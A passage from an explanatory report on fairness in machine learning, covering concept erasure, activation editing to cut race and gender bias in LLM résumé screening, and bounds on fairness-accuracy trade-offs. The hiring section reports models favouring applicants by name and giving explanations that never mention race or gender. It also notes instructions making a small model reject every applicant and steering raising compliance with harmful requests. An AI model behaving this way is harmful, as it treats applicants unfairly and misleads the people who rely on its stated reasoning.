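1. Train a small encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the attribute, while keeping the HSIC high between its output and the original representation, the round's input and, if available, the task labels.
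2. Recombine the output into new features that are as informative as possible about those same things and uncorrelated with the attribute. These features are the input to the next round.

After each round, Akbari and colleagues trained several nonlinear probes to predict the attribute, recorded the highest accuracy any of them reached, and measured performance on the task. These measurements give a trade-off curve showing how much utility is lost with each further reduction in leakage. On Bias in Bios and two sets of tweets, Obliviator reduced the probes' accuracy to about chance and kept more utility than older methods at every level of leakage. For unmodified BERT representations without task labels, the best of the older methods left probe accuracy 8 to 12 percentage points above chance.

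Task labels helped most towards the end, when the remaining gender information was most mixed up with occupation. The choice of language model also mattered. When labels were used with representations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, occupation accuracy fell only slightly. Akbari and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the trade-off depends on the model and isn't necessarily inherent in the world. They are partly right, but some of the loss in accuracy comes from differences in base rates, which a better language model can't change.

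### Rebuilding the original

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, objected to the way Obliviator preserves information. Shrinking every number in a representation by the same factor loses no information, but it can change the HSIC, so a high HSIC is an unreliable sign that the information is still there. They used a more direct test: whether a second network, the decoder, can rebuild the original from the erased representation and the attribute. The training loss is

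L = ‖z − d(z′, a)‖² + λ · HSIC(z′, a)

Here z′ is the erased representation and d is the decoder. The decoder receives the attribute separately, so the encoder doesn't need to store it in z′.

Their theorem says that if the decoder rebuilds every original exactly, and z′ is independent of the attribute, then z′ hides the attribute from every possible probe and keeps as much other information as possible. The main step is an equation that holds whenever z′ is independent of a:

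I(z; z′) = H(z | a) − H(z | z′, a)

The left side is the information that the erased representation keeps about the original. H(z | a) is the uncertainty about the original once the attribute is known, and it depends only on the data. H(z | z′, a) is the uncertainty that remains once the erased representation is also known. Exact reconstruction makes this second term zero, so the left side is as large as it can be. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will meet either condition.

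The method also relies on a strong assumption. Simai and colleagues suppose that each representation consists of two independent parts, the attribute and everything worth keeping. This assumption fails in the four-person example, where both people in group B are at (0, 0). To rebuild group A's two people, the encoder has to give them different codes, but group B's two people share one code. The distribution of codes therefore differs between the groups, so z′ reveals something about the group. The assumption would hold if group B's people were at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The encoder could then keep the second coordinate, which would have the same distribution in both groups, and the decoder could restore the first from the group.

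Real data looks more like the second case. Most of the surgeons in Bias in Bios are men, so a representation that reveals who is a surgeon also reveals something about gender. No encoder can keep all the information about occupation and hide gender completely.

Simai and colleagues examined this problem with artificial data. They tried to preserve three numbers and made the attribute depend on the first to an adjustable degree. A probe's accuracy on the attribute stayed near chance however strong the dependence was. The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the first became gradually harder to recover as the dependence grew. So the method still works when the assumption fails, but it loses information tied to the attribute. In a hiring tool, that would presumably include evidence that helps tell surgeons from nurses.

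Simai and colleagues erased gender from BERT representations of the Bias in Bios dataset without using occupation labels. A probe's accuracy on gender fell to about 56%, where chance is 53.7%, while accuracy on occupation was still about 74%. The table compares these results with those of the other nonlinear methods.

| BERT representation of Bias in Bios | Gender recovered | Occupation accuracy |
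|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, no occupation labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with occupation labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

The comparison is somewhat uneven. The figures for the original and for density matching are averages over five runs by Saillenfest and Lemberger. The others come from Simai and colleagues, who trained each method five times and reported the run with the best trade-off. Picking the best run favours methods whose results vary a lot, and makes all of those figures somewhat better than a user should expect from a single run. A lead of 13 points over Obliviator with labels is probably too large for that alone to explain.

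The new method gave similar results for other language models, though it did not always remove gender as completely. With DeepSeek representations, occupation accuracy was 76% and gender accuracy was about 57%. With Llama, occupation accuracy was 81%, but a probe could still predict gender correctly about 63% of the time, 9 points above chance.

Simai and colleagues also used the two sets of tweets to test directly whether the erased representations were independent of race, which was inferred from dialect. They compared the HSIC between the representations and the race labels with its values after randomly shuffling the labels. With samples of 1,000 tweets, the test never detected dependence. With 5,000, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 samples from one dataset and 10 of 20 from the other. The representations therefore still contain some information about race, but detecting it takes a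 lot of data.

### Matching the method to the access

All these methods require access to the representations, so a company that sees only a model's final answers cannot use them. They also need examples labelled with the protected attribute, except for the 2016 projection, which needs only a list of word pairs. The labels are needed to fit the edit but not to apply it to new people.

If the later classifier is linear and the task is unknown, LEACE is the obvious first choice because it is fast and exact on the data used to fit it. INLP and R-LACE are now mainly of historical interest for this purpose. When task labels are available, SPLICE is worth trying if the existing classifier has to stay in place or its training is regularised. If the goal is a small gap in true positive rates, task-conditional LEACE has a more suitable objective, though its published tests measured leakage and accuracy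 rather than that gap.

A linear edit isn't enough when the recipients might use neural networks. The method of Simai and colleagues has the best published results without task labels, and Obliviator can use task labels if they are available. Both replace the representation with a new one, so any existing classifier needs retraining. Density matching keeps the original coordinates, so an existing classifier can still run on the result, but with a greater loss of accuracy. Whoever shares erased representations also has to withhold the original text, or the recipient can run the encoder on it again.

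An engineer who can train the whole model has less reason to wait until training is over to remove a protected attribute, and can instead train with an adversary or a penalty aimed directly at the outcome gap. A language model that writes text may have no separate classifier to retrain, so engineers apply similar edits to its internal representations while it runs.

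## Editing the activations of large language models

The erasure methods tested on BERT edit one list of numbers per biography. A large language model that writes text computes an activation for each token at every layer, then picks the next token, adds it to the text and repeats. For a résumé of 1,000 tokens, a model with 40 layers computes 40,000 activations, and no single activation summarises the applicant.

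Fitting LEACE to these activations requires knowing which group each one belongs to. A whole biography has an obvious label, the person's gender, but a token such as "Python" or "2014" has none. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) gives this lack of labels as the reason the older methods have limited use in large language models. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of a language model, but every word has its own part-of-speech label.

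Editing a single activation may achieve little. Later tokens draw on the activations of earlier ones, so information about a name can still reach the answer through unedited activations. Each edit also changes what all the later layers receive, so Belrose and colleagues fitted their edits in order, applying each one before fitting the next. The rest of the model must be able to work with the edited activations without retraining.

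### Adding, deleting and shifting

Most of these edits start from a direction. Engineers run the model on two sets of texts, for example applications with Black-sounding and White-sounding names, and subtract one set's average activation from the other's. Let u be that direction, scaled to length 1, and v any activation. As in the projection for word embeddings, v·u is how far v extends along u. The edits are:

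- Adding a steering vector: v′ = v + αu
- Deleting the direction: v′ = v − (v·u)u
- Shifting to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u)u + bu

In the last formula, b is halfway between the two groups' average values of v·u. This is a form of affine concept editing, which Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose developed in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) to control when a model refuses a request.

Suppose v·u averages 12 for applications with Black names and 10 for those with White names. Adding −1 times u lowers v·u by 1 for every application, so one at 12.5 moves to 11.5, and the averages become 11 and 9, still 2 apart. Deleting the direction sets v·u to 0 for every application, and shifting to the midpoint sets it to 11.

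Deleting and shifting remove the same information, since both give everyone the same value along u. But values near 11 occurred throughout the model's training, and 0 may never have occurred. Marshall and colleagues argue that zero is not inherently neutral. Typical activations are often far from it, so deletion can move them somewhere the later layers can't process properly, and the model then outputs nonsense. LEACE also avoids this problem because it leaves the overall average activation unchanged.

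### A gap that returns with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks tested the midpoint edit on hiring decisions. They took 120 real résumés from people in information technology, left out nine very long ones, and made versions of each remaining résumé with names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White, male or female applicant. The model acted as a screening agent and decided whether to interview each applicant. Since the versions of a résumé were otherwise identical, any difference in interview rates came from the names and pronouns.

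Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias:

1. A reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal, with a request not to be biased against political orientations.
2. A warning, taken from earlier research at Anthropic, that demographic characteristics must not influence the decision, whether for or against disadvantaged groups, and that discrimination would have legal consequences.
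3. A request to look for hidden assumptions, and to check that any requirement the applicant fails to meet is really necessary for the job.
4. A statement of several paragraphs on fair hiring, which mentions that a language model might favour one group even with good intentions.

With a simple prompt, these instructions seemed to work, and the racial gap in the four open models averaged 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap rose to almost 12 points in Mistral Small 24B and was between 6 and 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For single instructions, the gap reached 15 points.

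The gaps consistently favoured Black over White applicants and, by smaller margins, women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from the Meta careers page text left gaps of similar size, and text from Palantir's page produced gaps in the same direction, which suggests that the diversity language was not the main cause.

Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering helped with only some prompts. When the prompt included Meta's details, the average racial gap was between 0 and 4 points. When it also said to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%, the gap was between 5 and 8 points. The explanations were no use for detecting the bias, because neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any that mentioned race or gender. In one case, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted "Tamika Williams", citing her transferable skills from government work, but rejected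 "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, citing among other reasons his lack of experience at a modern technology company.

### The four steps of the edit

Karvonen and Marks found the directions for race and gender in a separate set of short artificial scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, and then applied them to the real résumés. At each layer, the procedure is:

1. Average the activations over all tokens for each group. Call the two averages r₊ and r₋.
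2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by the standard deviation of the activations at that position, and scale the result to length 1. This gives u.
3. Calculate the midpoint, b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. While the model runs, replace every activation v with v′ = v − Σ(v·u − b)u, where the sum covers the race direction and the gender direction.

The averages in step 1 need only one label per text, which avoids the problem with labelling tokens. The edit then applies to every token at every layer.

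The division in step 2 stops positions with very large values from dominating the direction. But u then no longer points exactly along the difference between the groups' averages, so the edit doesn't make those averages equal, and a linear probe could still detect some difference. Karvonen and Marks were trying to remove only the influence of race and gender on the decision, not every trace of them.

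### What the edit changed

The table shows the results with Meta's details, averaged over the four instructions. The gaps are in percentage points. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Racial gap, before → after | Interview rate, before → after | MMLU score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → 0.6 | 39.7% → 32.9% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → 0.5 | 79.6% → 79.3% | 75.7% → 75.2% |
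| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 83.1% → 86.7% | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 53.5% → 67.0% | 73.2% → 69.5% |

Karvonen and Marks report gaps that were typically under 1 point and below 2.5 points in every setting they tried, including General Motors' details combined with the top 10% instruction. MMLU scores fell by less than half a point for Mistral and Gemma-2, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma-3 models.

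The averages somewhat understate the remaining gaps, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. After the edit, Mistral favoured White applicants by 3.2 and 1.8 points under two of the instructions, and Black applicants by 0.9 and 1.8 under the other two. Under the third instruction, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points, up from 3.6 before the edit. Each group had only about 220 decisions per instruction, so some of this is probably chance, but the large racial gaps clearly shrank.

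The edit also changed the interview rates. Karvonen and Marks attribute this mainly to the correction of the bias, which is plausible for Mistral, where the rate for White applicants hardly changed and the rate for Black applicants fell to meet it. But correcting the bias can't fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B, which accepted 48% of White applicants and 59% of Black applicants before the edit, and 67% of both afterwards. Because the rates rose for both groups, an employer using the edited model would have had many more interviews.

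Plain deletion worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral in early trials, but it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers. This is probably because Gemma-3's activations are exceptionally large. If typical values along u are far from zero, setting them to zero is a huge change, and the edit repeats it at every layer. Shifting to the midpoint moves each activation only to the middle of its normal range. Dividing by the standard deviations also reduced how much the Gemma-3 models lost on MMLU.

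### When only a college gives a clue

Removing names and pronouns is simpler than editing a model, but it leaves other clues to a candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks tested one of these by adding a line to anonymised résumés that listed active membership in a college's "Alumni Tech Network". The college was either historically Black (Howard in Washington or Morehouse in Atlanta) or mostly White (Georgetown in Washington or Emory in Atlanta).

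All four open models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, by averages of 2 to 8 points. The edit reduced the gaps to between 0.3 and 2.2 points, although the 2.2-point gap, in Gemma-3 12B, now favoured applicants from the other colleges. The edit reduced the gaps even though its directions came from artificial scenarios unrelated to colleges.

A college also indicates prestige and region, so the original gap may not have been entirely due to race. Karvonen and Marks respond that editing a direction fitted to race removed most of the gap. This is decent evidence, but an edit that also shifts interview rates could narrow a gap for other reasons, and they don't report testing an unrelated direction as a control.

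### Weaker results in smaller models

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. They wrote short artificial profiles for university admissions and hiring, with names that suggested an Asian, Black, Latino or White applicant. Gemma favoured White and Asian applicants, unlike the models in the résumé experiments. Instructions against bias made the results worse. One more than doubled Gemma's bias in hiring, and several made the model reject every applicant.

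Their bias score is the standard deviation of the model's four decisions on the same profile, one for each race, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. It is 0 if race never changes a decision and 50 if the model accepts every profile for two races and rejects it for the other two. Because differences in opposite directions can't cancel out across profiles, the score is a stricter test than the gap between average acceptance rates.

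Instead of subtracting averages, Nguyen and Tan trained a program to find the part of the activation that carries race. It looks for a projection P such that swapping that part between two applicants, s and t, has the same effect on the decision as swapping their names:

v′ = (v_t − P·v_t) + P·v_s

For Gemma, the swap worked best when P covered 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions, at the last token of the prompt and a single layer. It then gave the expected decision about 85% of the time.

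They tried two edits with this P: replacing everyone's P·v with the average over all races, and deleting it. Averaging lowered Gemma's bias score from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring. Deletion lowered the admissions score further, to 2.6, but in hiring it made the model reject every applicant, as did deleting 500 random dimensions. As with Gemma-3, the model keeps working when the edit uses a typical value but may not when it uses zero.

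The edit also transferred poorly. Averaging fitted on admissions still worked for hiring, but it cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4% when the same admissions profiles appeared as a bulleted list instead of a sentence. For LLaMA, averaging reduced bias by 32% in admissions but failed in hiring.

Karvonen and Marks knew of this result and fitted their directions on artificial text partly to see whether those directions would transfer. They did, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say why. The larger models may represent race more consistently. Changing one direction per attribute is also a much smaller edit than changing 500 dimensions, and a direction averaged over many scenarios may depend less on the wording of any one prompt.

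### Steering away from stereotyped answers

Adding the same vector to every activation can push a model towards a different kind of answer, though it can't bring two groups closer together. Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) did this in *Shifting Perspectives* with the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions that invite stereotypes. In one, police stop a car carrying David Li and Timothy Schneider for speeding, and the question is who was driving, but the text doesn't identify the driver. Mistral 7B answered "David Li" without the steering vector and "Can't answer" with it.

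In one study, researchers built 300 pairs of prompts for each of eight kinds of bias, such as age or race. One prompt in each pair ended in a more stereotyped answer than the other. The steering vector was the main direction of the differences between the paired prompts' activations. The researchers added it at layer 13 or 14 and chose its strength using separate questions. Average accuracy on the BBQ benchmark rose from 52% to 65%, compared with 61% when they used an instruction to be fair. On CLEAR-Bias, a set of questions that try to trick a model into stereotyping, the share of unstereotyped answers rose by 8 points. On a third benchmark, StereoSet, the average gain was only 1 point, and the result for religion got worse.

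The MMLU score fell from 50.7% to 46.8%. Siddique and colleagues point out that the alternatives lowered the score further, to 34.4% with the instruction to be fair and 27.3% after further training on the same BBQ questions. But the further training left the model little better than random guessing, which scores 25% on MMLU, so a better-tuned version would have been a fairer comparison. The BBQ scores are also hard to interpret. "Can't answer" is correct for half of the questions, so a vector that only made the model more cautious would raise accuracy on that half. These results are therefore weak evidence about hiring, where the model has to decide.

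### Side effects

MMLU measures only one kind of damage. In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues published a much broader set of tests in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They used 23 methods to make two Gemma-2 models bring a given concept into their answers, and compared the side effects on 11 measures, including fluency, mathematics, refusals, truthfulness and bias on BBQ. They repeated most of the tests for hundreds of concepts.

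Every activation edit that made a model express the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt did also caused more side effects overall. Stronger edits generally caused more side effects. On English questions, a prompt raised the larger model's concept score by 1.08 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered the relevance of its answers by 0.04 on the same scale. One of the best edits raised the concept score by 1.41 and lowered relevance by 0.20. Adding a simple difference of averages raised the concept score by 0.46 and lowered relevance by 0.38.

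This seems to contradict the hiring experiments, where prompts failed and an edit worked, but the tasks are very different. A prompt can easily get a model to mention something, but getting it to ignore something it has already read may be much harder. Yang and colleagues also didn't test affine concept editing, and they studied bias only as a side effect.

*SteeringSafety* (2025) tested five methods, including affine concept editing, on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. All five often changed behaviours well outside their target, and these can include other kinds of bias. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, report that steering vectors can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests, though removing one component of the vector largely corrects this.

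### Where the evidence stops

The best results for affine editing of bias come from one study of four open models, the newest from early 2025. Karvonen and Marks measured bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but couldn't edit these models, because only the companies that run them have access to the activations. An employer that uses a commercial model through its public interface therefore can't apply the method.

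The résumés came from one profession, and most prompts had no detailed job description. The edits covered Black and White applicants, and men and women. Karvonen and Marks didn't test age, disability or other ethnic groups, or whether the edit works equally well for every combination of race and gender. Nobody has yet tested their edit for a full set of side effects on the same models.

The résumés had no correct answers to check the models' decisions against, so the experiments show that the edited models treat matched applicants more equally, but not whether they still pick the better candidates. A model that chose at random would also have no gap between groups on average. Each résumé appeared with every kind of name, so the groups were equally qualified by design. Equal interview rates therefore didn't require the model to pass over better candidates, as they can when the groups' qualifications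 differ.

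## When reducing the number must cost accuracy

When two groups have different base rates, even a perfectly accurate model would have to make errors to close the demographic parity gap. The two base rates are enough to calculate the minimum error in advance.

### A lower bound on errors

Han Zhao and Geoffrey Gordon proved this bound in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. If a model's predictions satisfy demographic parity, then

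error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ |base rate of group 1 − base rate of group 2|

In this proof, p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' base rates. Parity means that the same share q of each group gets a yes.

1. Perfect predictions would give a yes to a share p₁ of group 1. Each error adds or removes one yes, so getting from p₁ to q takes an error rate of at least |p₁ − q|.
2. For the same reason, the error rate in group 2 is at least |p₂ − q|.
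3. The distance from p₁ to p₂ can't be longer than the distance from p₁ to q plus the distance from q to p₂. The two error rates therefore add up to at least |p₁ − p₂|.

It follows that at least one group has an error rate of half the difference or more.

For the company with base rates of 50% and 30%, the bound is 0.20, and accepting the best 40% or the best 50% of each group meets it exactly. In both groups, the best 30% are all qualified and the bottom 50% are all unqualified. The 20% in between are all qualified in group 1 and all unqualified in group 2, so wherever the company sets the cutoff in this range, the two groups' error rates add up to 20%.

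If the company tolerates some gap, the bound falls by the size of that gap:

sum of error rates ≥ difference in base rates − demographic parity gap

If the groups' acceptance rates may still differ by 0.05, their error rates must add up to at least 0.15. For example, the company could accept 45% of group 1 and 40% of group 2. It would then reject 25 qualified people in group 1, an error rate of 5%, and accept 50 unqualified people in group 2, an error rate of 10%. The total would be 75 errors, compared with 100 if the acceptance rates were equal.

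The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so the bound applies to every method that narrows the parity gap. It also applies to representations, because Madras and colleagues proved that the parity gap of any classifier trained on a representation can't exceed the best possible adversary's score. If that score is 0.05 for the company's applicants, the error rates of any such classifier add up to at least 0.15.

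### What the bound leaves out

The theorem sets a minimum for the total error, not for the accuracy a particular model loses. On the Adult dataset, the base rates of 31.0% and 11.3% give a minimum of 0.197. But the error rates of Zhao and Gordon's ordinary neural network already added up to 0.275, so the theorem alone doesn't prove that this model had to get worse as the gap closed. If a model is already as accurate as its inputs allow, changing its predictions can only lower its accuracy or leave it the same. Most real models are somewhat less accurate than that, so they have a little room to improve.

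The bound also applies to the error rates within each group, regardless of the groups' sizes. If group 2 made up only 5% of the applicants, the company could accept the best 50% of each group and be wrong about just 1% of all applicants, even though it would be wrong about 20% of group 2.

A perfect predictor has no true positive rate gap and satisfies equalized odds and accuracy parity whatever the base rates, so these criteria have no similar bound. The bound for demographic parity is also zero when base rates are equal. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines how the other criteria relate to demographic parity when base rates differ.

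Zhao and Gordon hoped that matching the groups' representations would at least bring accuracy parity closer. They proved that the accuracy gap is no larger than the sum of the noise in the labels, the distance between the groups' distributions, and how often the best decision rules for the two groups disagree. If the groups look identical and the labels have no noise, only a disagreement between the two rules can produce different base rates. The sum is therefore never smaller than the difference in base rates, so the theorem can't guarantee an accuracy gap below that difference. On Adult, their strongest setting reduced the parity gap from 0.189 to 0.028, but the accuracy gap only from 0.115 to 0.112.

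When no model can be perfect, accuracy parity may increase the overall error even if base rates are equal. Suppose the best possible model is wrong about 20% of one group, whose outcomes are harder to predict, and about 5% of another group of the same size. Its overall error is 12.5%. No model can do better than 20% on the first group, so equalising the error rates means raising the second group's to at least 20%, which raises the overall error to at least 20% too. Khoat Than's *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) turns this reasoning into a general bound on the overall error, given the ratio between the two groups' errors.

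The bound applies to fewer measures than the paper suggests. Than's paper lists demographic parity and equalized odds as special cases, but its theorem requires a cost that even the best model can't avoid. For these two measures, the cost is the number of yes answers or of one type of error, and a model can reduce it to zero by giving everyone the same answer.

A second theorem in the paper concerns tasks for which a perfect and fair rule exists. For any learning algorithm, there is some such task on which the expected ratio between the groups' errors is at least 1/4. Than concludes that limited data alone create disparity. But the ratio is 1 when two groups have equal errors of any appreciable size, so a lower bound of 1/4 doesn't rule out equality. Limited data can still cause disparity in practice, because small groups supply fewer examples to learn from.

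Than also shows that a gap can persist, however much data there is, when a model is too simple to represent one group's pattern. The obvious remedy for this source of unfairness is a more flexible model, which accounted for most of the improvement in Google's policy classifier.

### Which combinations are possible

An engineer choosing a compromise between accuracy and bias needs to know more than the minimum error at a gap of zero. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) maps the available compromises on what it calls the information plane, where each representation Z is a point. The horizontal position is I(Y;Z), the information Z contains about the label, and the vertical position is I(A;Z), the information it contains about the protected attribute. The ideal point is at the bottom right, where Z contains all the information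 about the label and none about the attribute.

When base rates differ, no representation reaches that corner. Zhao and colleagues worked out how close it can get along each edge:

- If Z contains nothing about the attribute, I(Y;Z) is at most H(Y) − Δ·H(A).
- If Z contains everything about the label, I(A;Z) is at least I(A;Y).

H(Y) and H(A) are the uncertainty about the label and the attribute, respectively, before anyone sees Z, and Δ is the difference in base rates. For the company's applicants, H(Y) is 0.97 bits, H(A) is 1 bit and Δ is 0.20. Hiding the group completely therefore loses 0.20 of the 0.97 bits of information about who is qualified.

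The three bands from the proof account for those 0.20 bits. Suppose the representation records only whether an applicant is in the top 30%, the middle 20% or the bottom 50% of their own group. Each band contains the same share of both groups, so knowing someone's band doesn't help predict their group. The label is certain in the top and bottom bands, but in the middle band it is as uncertain as a coin toss. That is 1 bit of uncertainty for 20% of applicants, or 0.20 bits on average.

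Removing the 0.03 bits of information about the group in a perfect predictor's output also removes more than six times as much information about the label.

An engineer can also mix two representations by using one for a random share of people and the other for the rest. This makes every point on the straight line between the two extremes achievable, which gives a test for a finished encoder. A better representation exists if

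I(A;Z) / I(A;Y) + H(Y|Z) / (Δ·H(A)) > 1

H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once Z is known. If an encoder for the company's applicants reveals 0.02 bits about the group and loses 0.10 bits about the label, the sum is about 0.67 + 0.50 = 1.17, so the encoder could be improved.

The test doesn't show how to build the better version, and an encoder that passes may still not be optimal, since the true limit may lie beyond the straight line. The formula also assumes that the inputs determine the label and the attribute exactly. On noisy data, a representation that is as good as the data allow can fail the test unless the engineer uses the versions of the formula that Zhao and colleagues give for that case.

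For numerical targets, such as a salary, they found the whole limit. Let ρ be the correlation between the target and the attribute, and α the share of the attribute's variance that Z can still explain. For α up to ρ², their formula for the largest share of the target's variance that Z can explain simplifies to

(√((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)) + ρ√α)²

With ρ = 0.5, Z can explain all of the target's variance if it also explains 25% of the attribute's. Reducing that 25% to 5% lowers the limit on the target's explained variance to 91%, and reducing it from 5% to zero lowers the limit to 75%. Removing the last 5 points therefore lowers the limit more than removing the first 20, which is a good reason to stop before zero. The parity bound is linear, so each point removed from the gap adds one point to the minimum sum of errors.

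*Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) gives upper and lower limits for a related case, in which the representation must be compact and may reveal a set amount about the attribute.

All these results assume that the distributions are known, but engineers have only samples. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) studied how close a model fitted to limited data can get to the best possible tradeoff between fairness and accuracy. They considered one linear model serving two groups, and measured unfairness as the difference between the groups' prediction errors. The distance from the best tradeoff shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample sizes, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

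The shortfall can also raise one group's error and lower the other's while the overall loss hardly changes, so a lender may end up with a different balance between the groups' errors from the one it chose. Fallah and colleagues recommend collecting repayment data on similar numbers of people from each group when the groups differ greatly in what predicts their outcomes and the lender can't learn about its applicants from other sources.

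### When the recorded labels are wrong

So far, an error has meant a prediction that differs from the recorded label. Now suppose half of each group is truly qualified, but the company's assessors held group 2 to a higher standard and recorded only its best 150 people as qualified. The records again show base rates of 50% and 30%. The table counts the errors among all 1,000 applicants.

| Who gets a yes | Errors according to the records | True errors |
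|---|---|---|
| Everyone recorded as qualified | 0 | 100 |
| Best 30% of each group | 100 | 200 |
| Best 40% of each group | 100 | 100 |
| Best 50% of each group | 100 | 0 |

According to the records, closing the parity gap reduces the number of correct decisions by 100 in each of the last three rows. In reality, it can correct all the assessors' mistakes, leave the number of errors unchanged, or double that number. We can't tell from the records which has happened.

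In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) demonstrated the effect in simulations, where they knew the true labels. They generated data in which the true label was unrelated to the protected attribute, changed some labels to the disadvantage of one group, and trained classifiers on the altered labels. The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate than an ordinary one when scored against the biased labels, but they were more accurate when scored against the true labels, and this advantage grew as the labels became more biased.

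Wick and colleagues repeated this with COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending from one Florida county, treating its labels as true and then adding bias to them. The result was the same when they removed people beforehand to make the base rates equal. When they left the base rates unequal, enforcing fairness lowered true accuracy at first and raised it only after they had added a lot of label bias. The benefit therefore depends on whether the groups are truly alike, which they leave for the reader to judge in each case.

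Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness constraint can completely undo the bias under certain conditions. The best possible rule must accept the same share of each group and make random errors at the same rate in both, so the true base rates are equal. The data must be accurate for the advantaged group. In the disadvantaged group, some people are missing, possibly more of the qualified than of the unqualified, and some of the remaining qualified people are wrongly labeled as unqualified. Who is missing or mislabeled is random among the qualified, and who is missing is random among the unqualified.

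Suppose the best rule accepts 90 people from the disadvantaged group, 60 of them qualified and 30 not. If two thirds of the qualified people are missing from the data, 20 qualified and 30 unqualified people remain. A model that minimises errors on this data will reject people like these, and it may reject everyone in the disadvantaged group.

Requiring equal true positive rates prevents the model from rejecting the whole disadvantaged group. Doing so would give that group a true positive rate of zero, so the model would also have to reject every qualified person in the advantaged group, which would cause far more errors. The best rule still satisfies the constraint on the damaged data because qualified people went missing at random, so the rule accepts the same share of those who remain.

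Blum and Stangl showed that the most accurate classifier that satisfies this constraint on the biased data is then the best rule for the true data. This holds however severe the bias is if the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population, the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, and some correctly labelled qualified people remain. The proof assumes unlimited data.

Other constraints are less dependable. Equalized odds works when people are missing from the data but fails when labels are wrong, because a qualified person mislabelled as unqualified counts as a false positive when the best rule accepts them. Blum and Stangl concluded that demographic parity fails in general. For example, if half the qualified people in one group are missing, the best rule accepts a smaller share of those who remain than of the other group, which violates parity.

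That conclusion doesn't hold when the only problem is wrong labels. No one is missing from the data in that case, and the parity gap doesn't depend on labels, so the best rule still satisfies parity. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) give conditions under which a demographic parity constraint also recovers the best rule. They prove that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and extend the result to other kinds of data for models that may decline to decide uncertain cases.

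The kind of bias also affects whether other remedies work. *How to be fair?* (2024) reports that a standard method of reweighting the training data corrected for biased selection of people but not for biased labels.

### When one group's evidence is weaker

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, reach a similar conclusion to Wick and colleagues from a different assumption, that the labels are right but the inputs are less informative for the disadvantaged group.

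In their numerical example, half of each group is qualified, and within each group the scores of qualified and unqualified people follow separate bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. Qualified people average 4 in both groups. Unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group, so they are harder to tell apart from qualified people in the disadvantaged group. The most accurate thresholds are halfway between the averages, at 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. With these thresholds, the error rates are 2.3% and 6.7%, and the model finds 97.7% of the qualified people in the advantaged group and 93.3% in the disadvantaged group.

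Lowering the disadvantaged group's threshold to 2 closes the true positive rate gap. But the model then wrongly accepts 15.9% of that group's unqualified people, and its error rate for the group rises to 9.1%. The base rates are equal, so Zhao and Gordon's bound doesn't capture this increase in error.

Dutta and colleagues proved that there is always an ideal version of the data for which the fair thresholds are also the most accurate. In this example, one such version has the disadvantaged group's unqualified members averaging 0, the same as other unqualified people. The theorem is a weak guide to practice because many ideal versions fit the same threshold, and the proof doesn't show that any of them is real. An employer that uses the threshold of 2 today still accepts the extra unqualified people.

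The result on collecting more information is more useful. An additional measurement makes it easier to separate qualified from unqualified people if and only if it contains information about the label that the existing inputs lack. The example adds a second score that averages 2 for qualified and 1 for unqualified members of the disadvantaged group. With the true positive rate still at 97.7%, the group's error rate falls from 9.1% to 7.3%.

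### Whether anyone can check the conditions

The recorded labels can't show whether the true base rates are equal, because the labels themselves are in doubt, but outside evidence sometimes can. Blum and Stangl point to alleged crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. Such evidence is harder to find for job qualifications or loan repayment.

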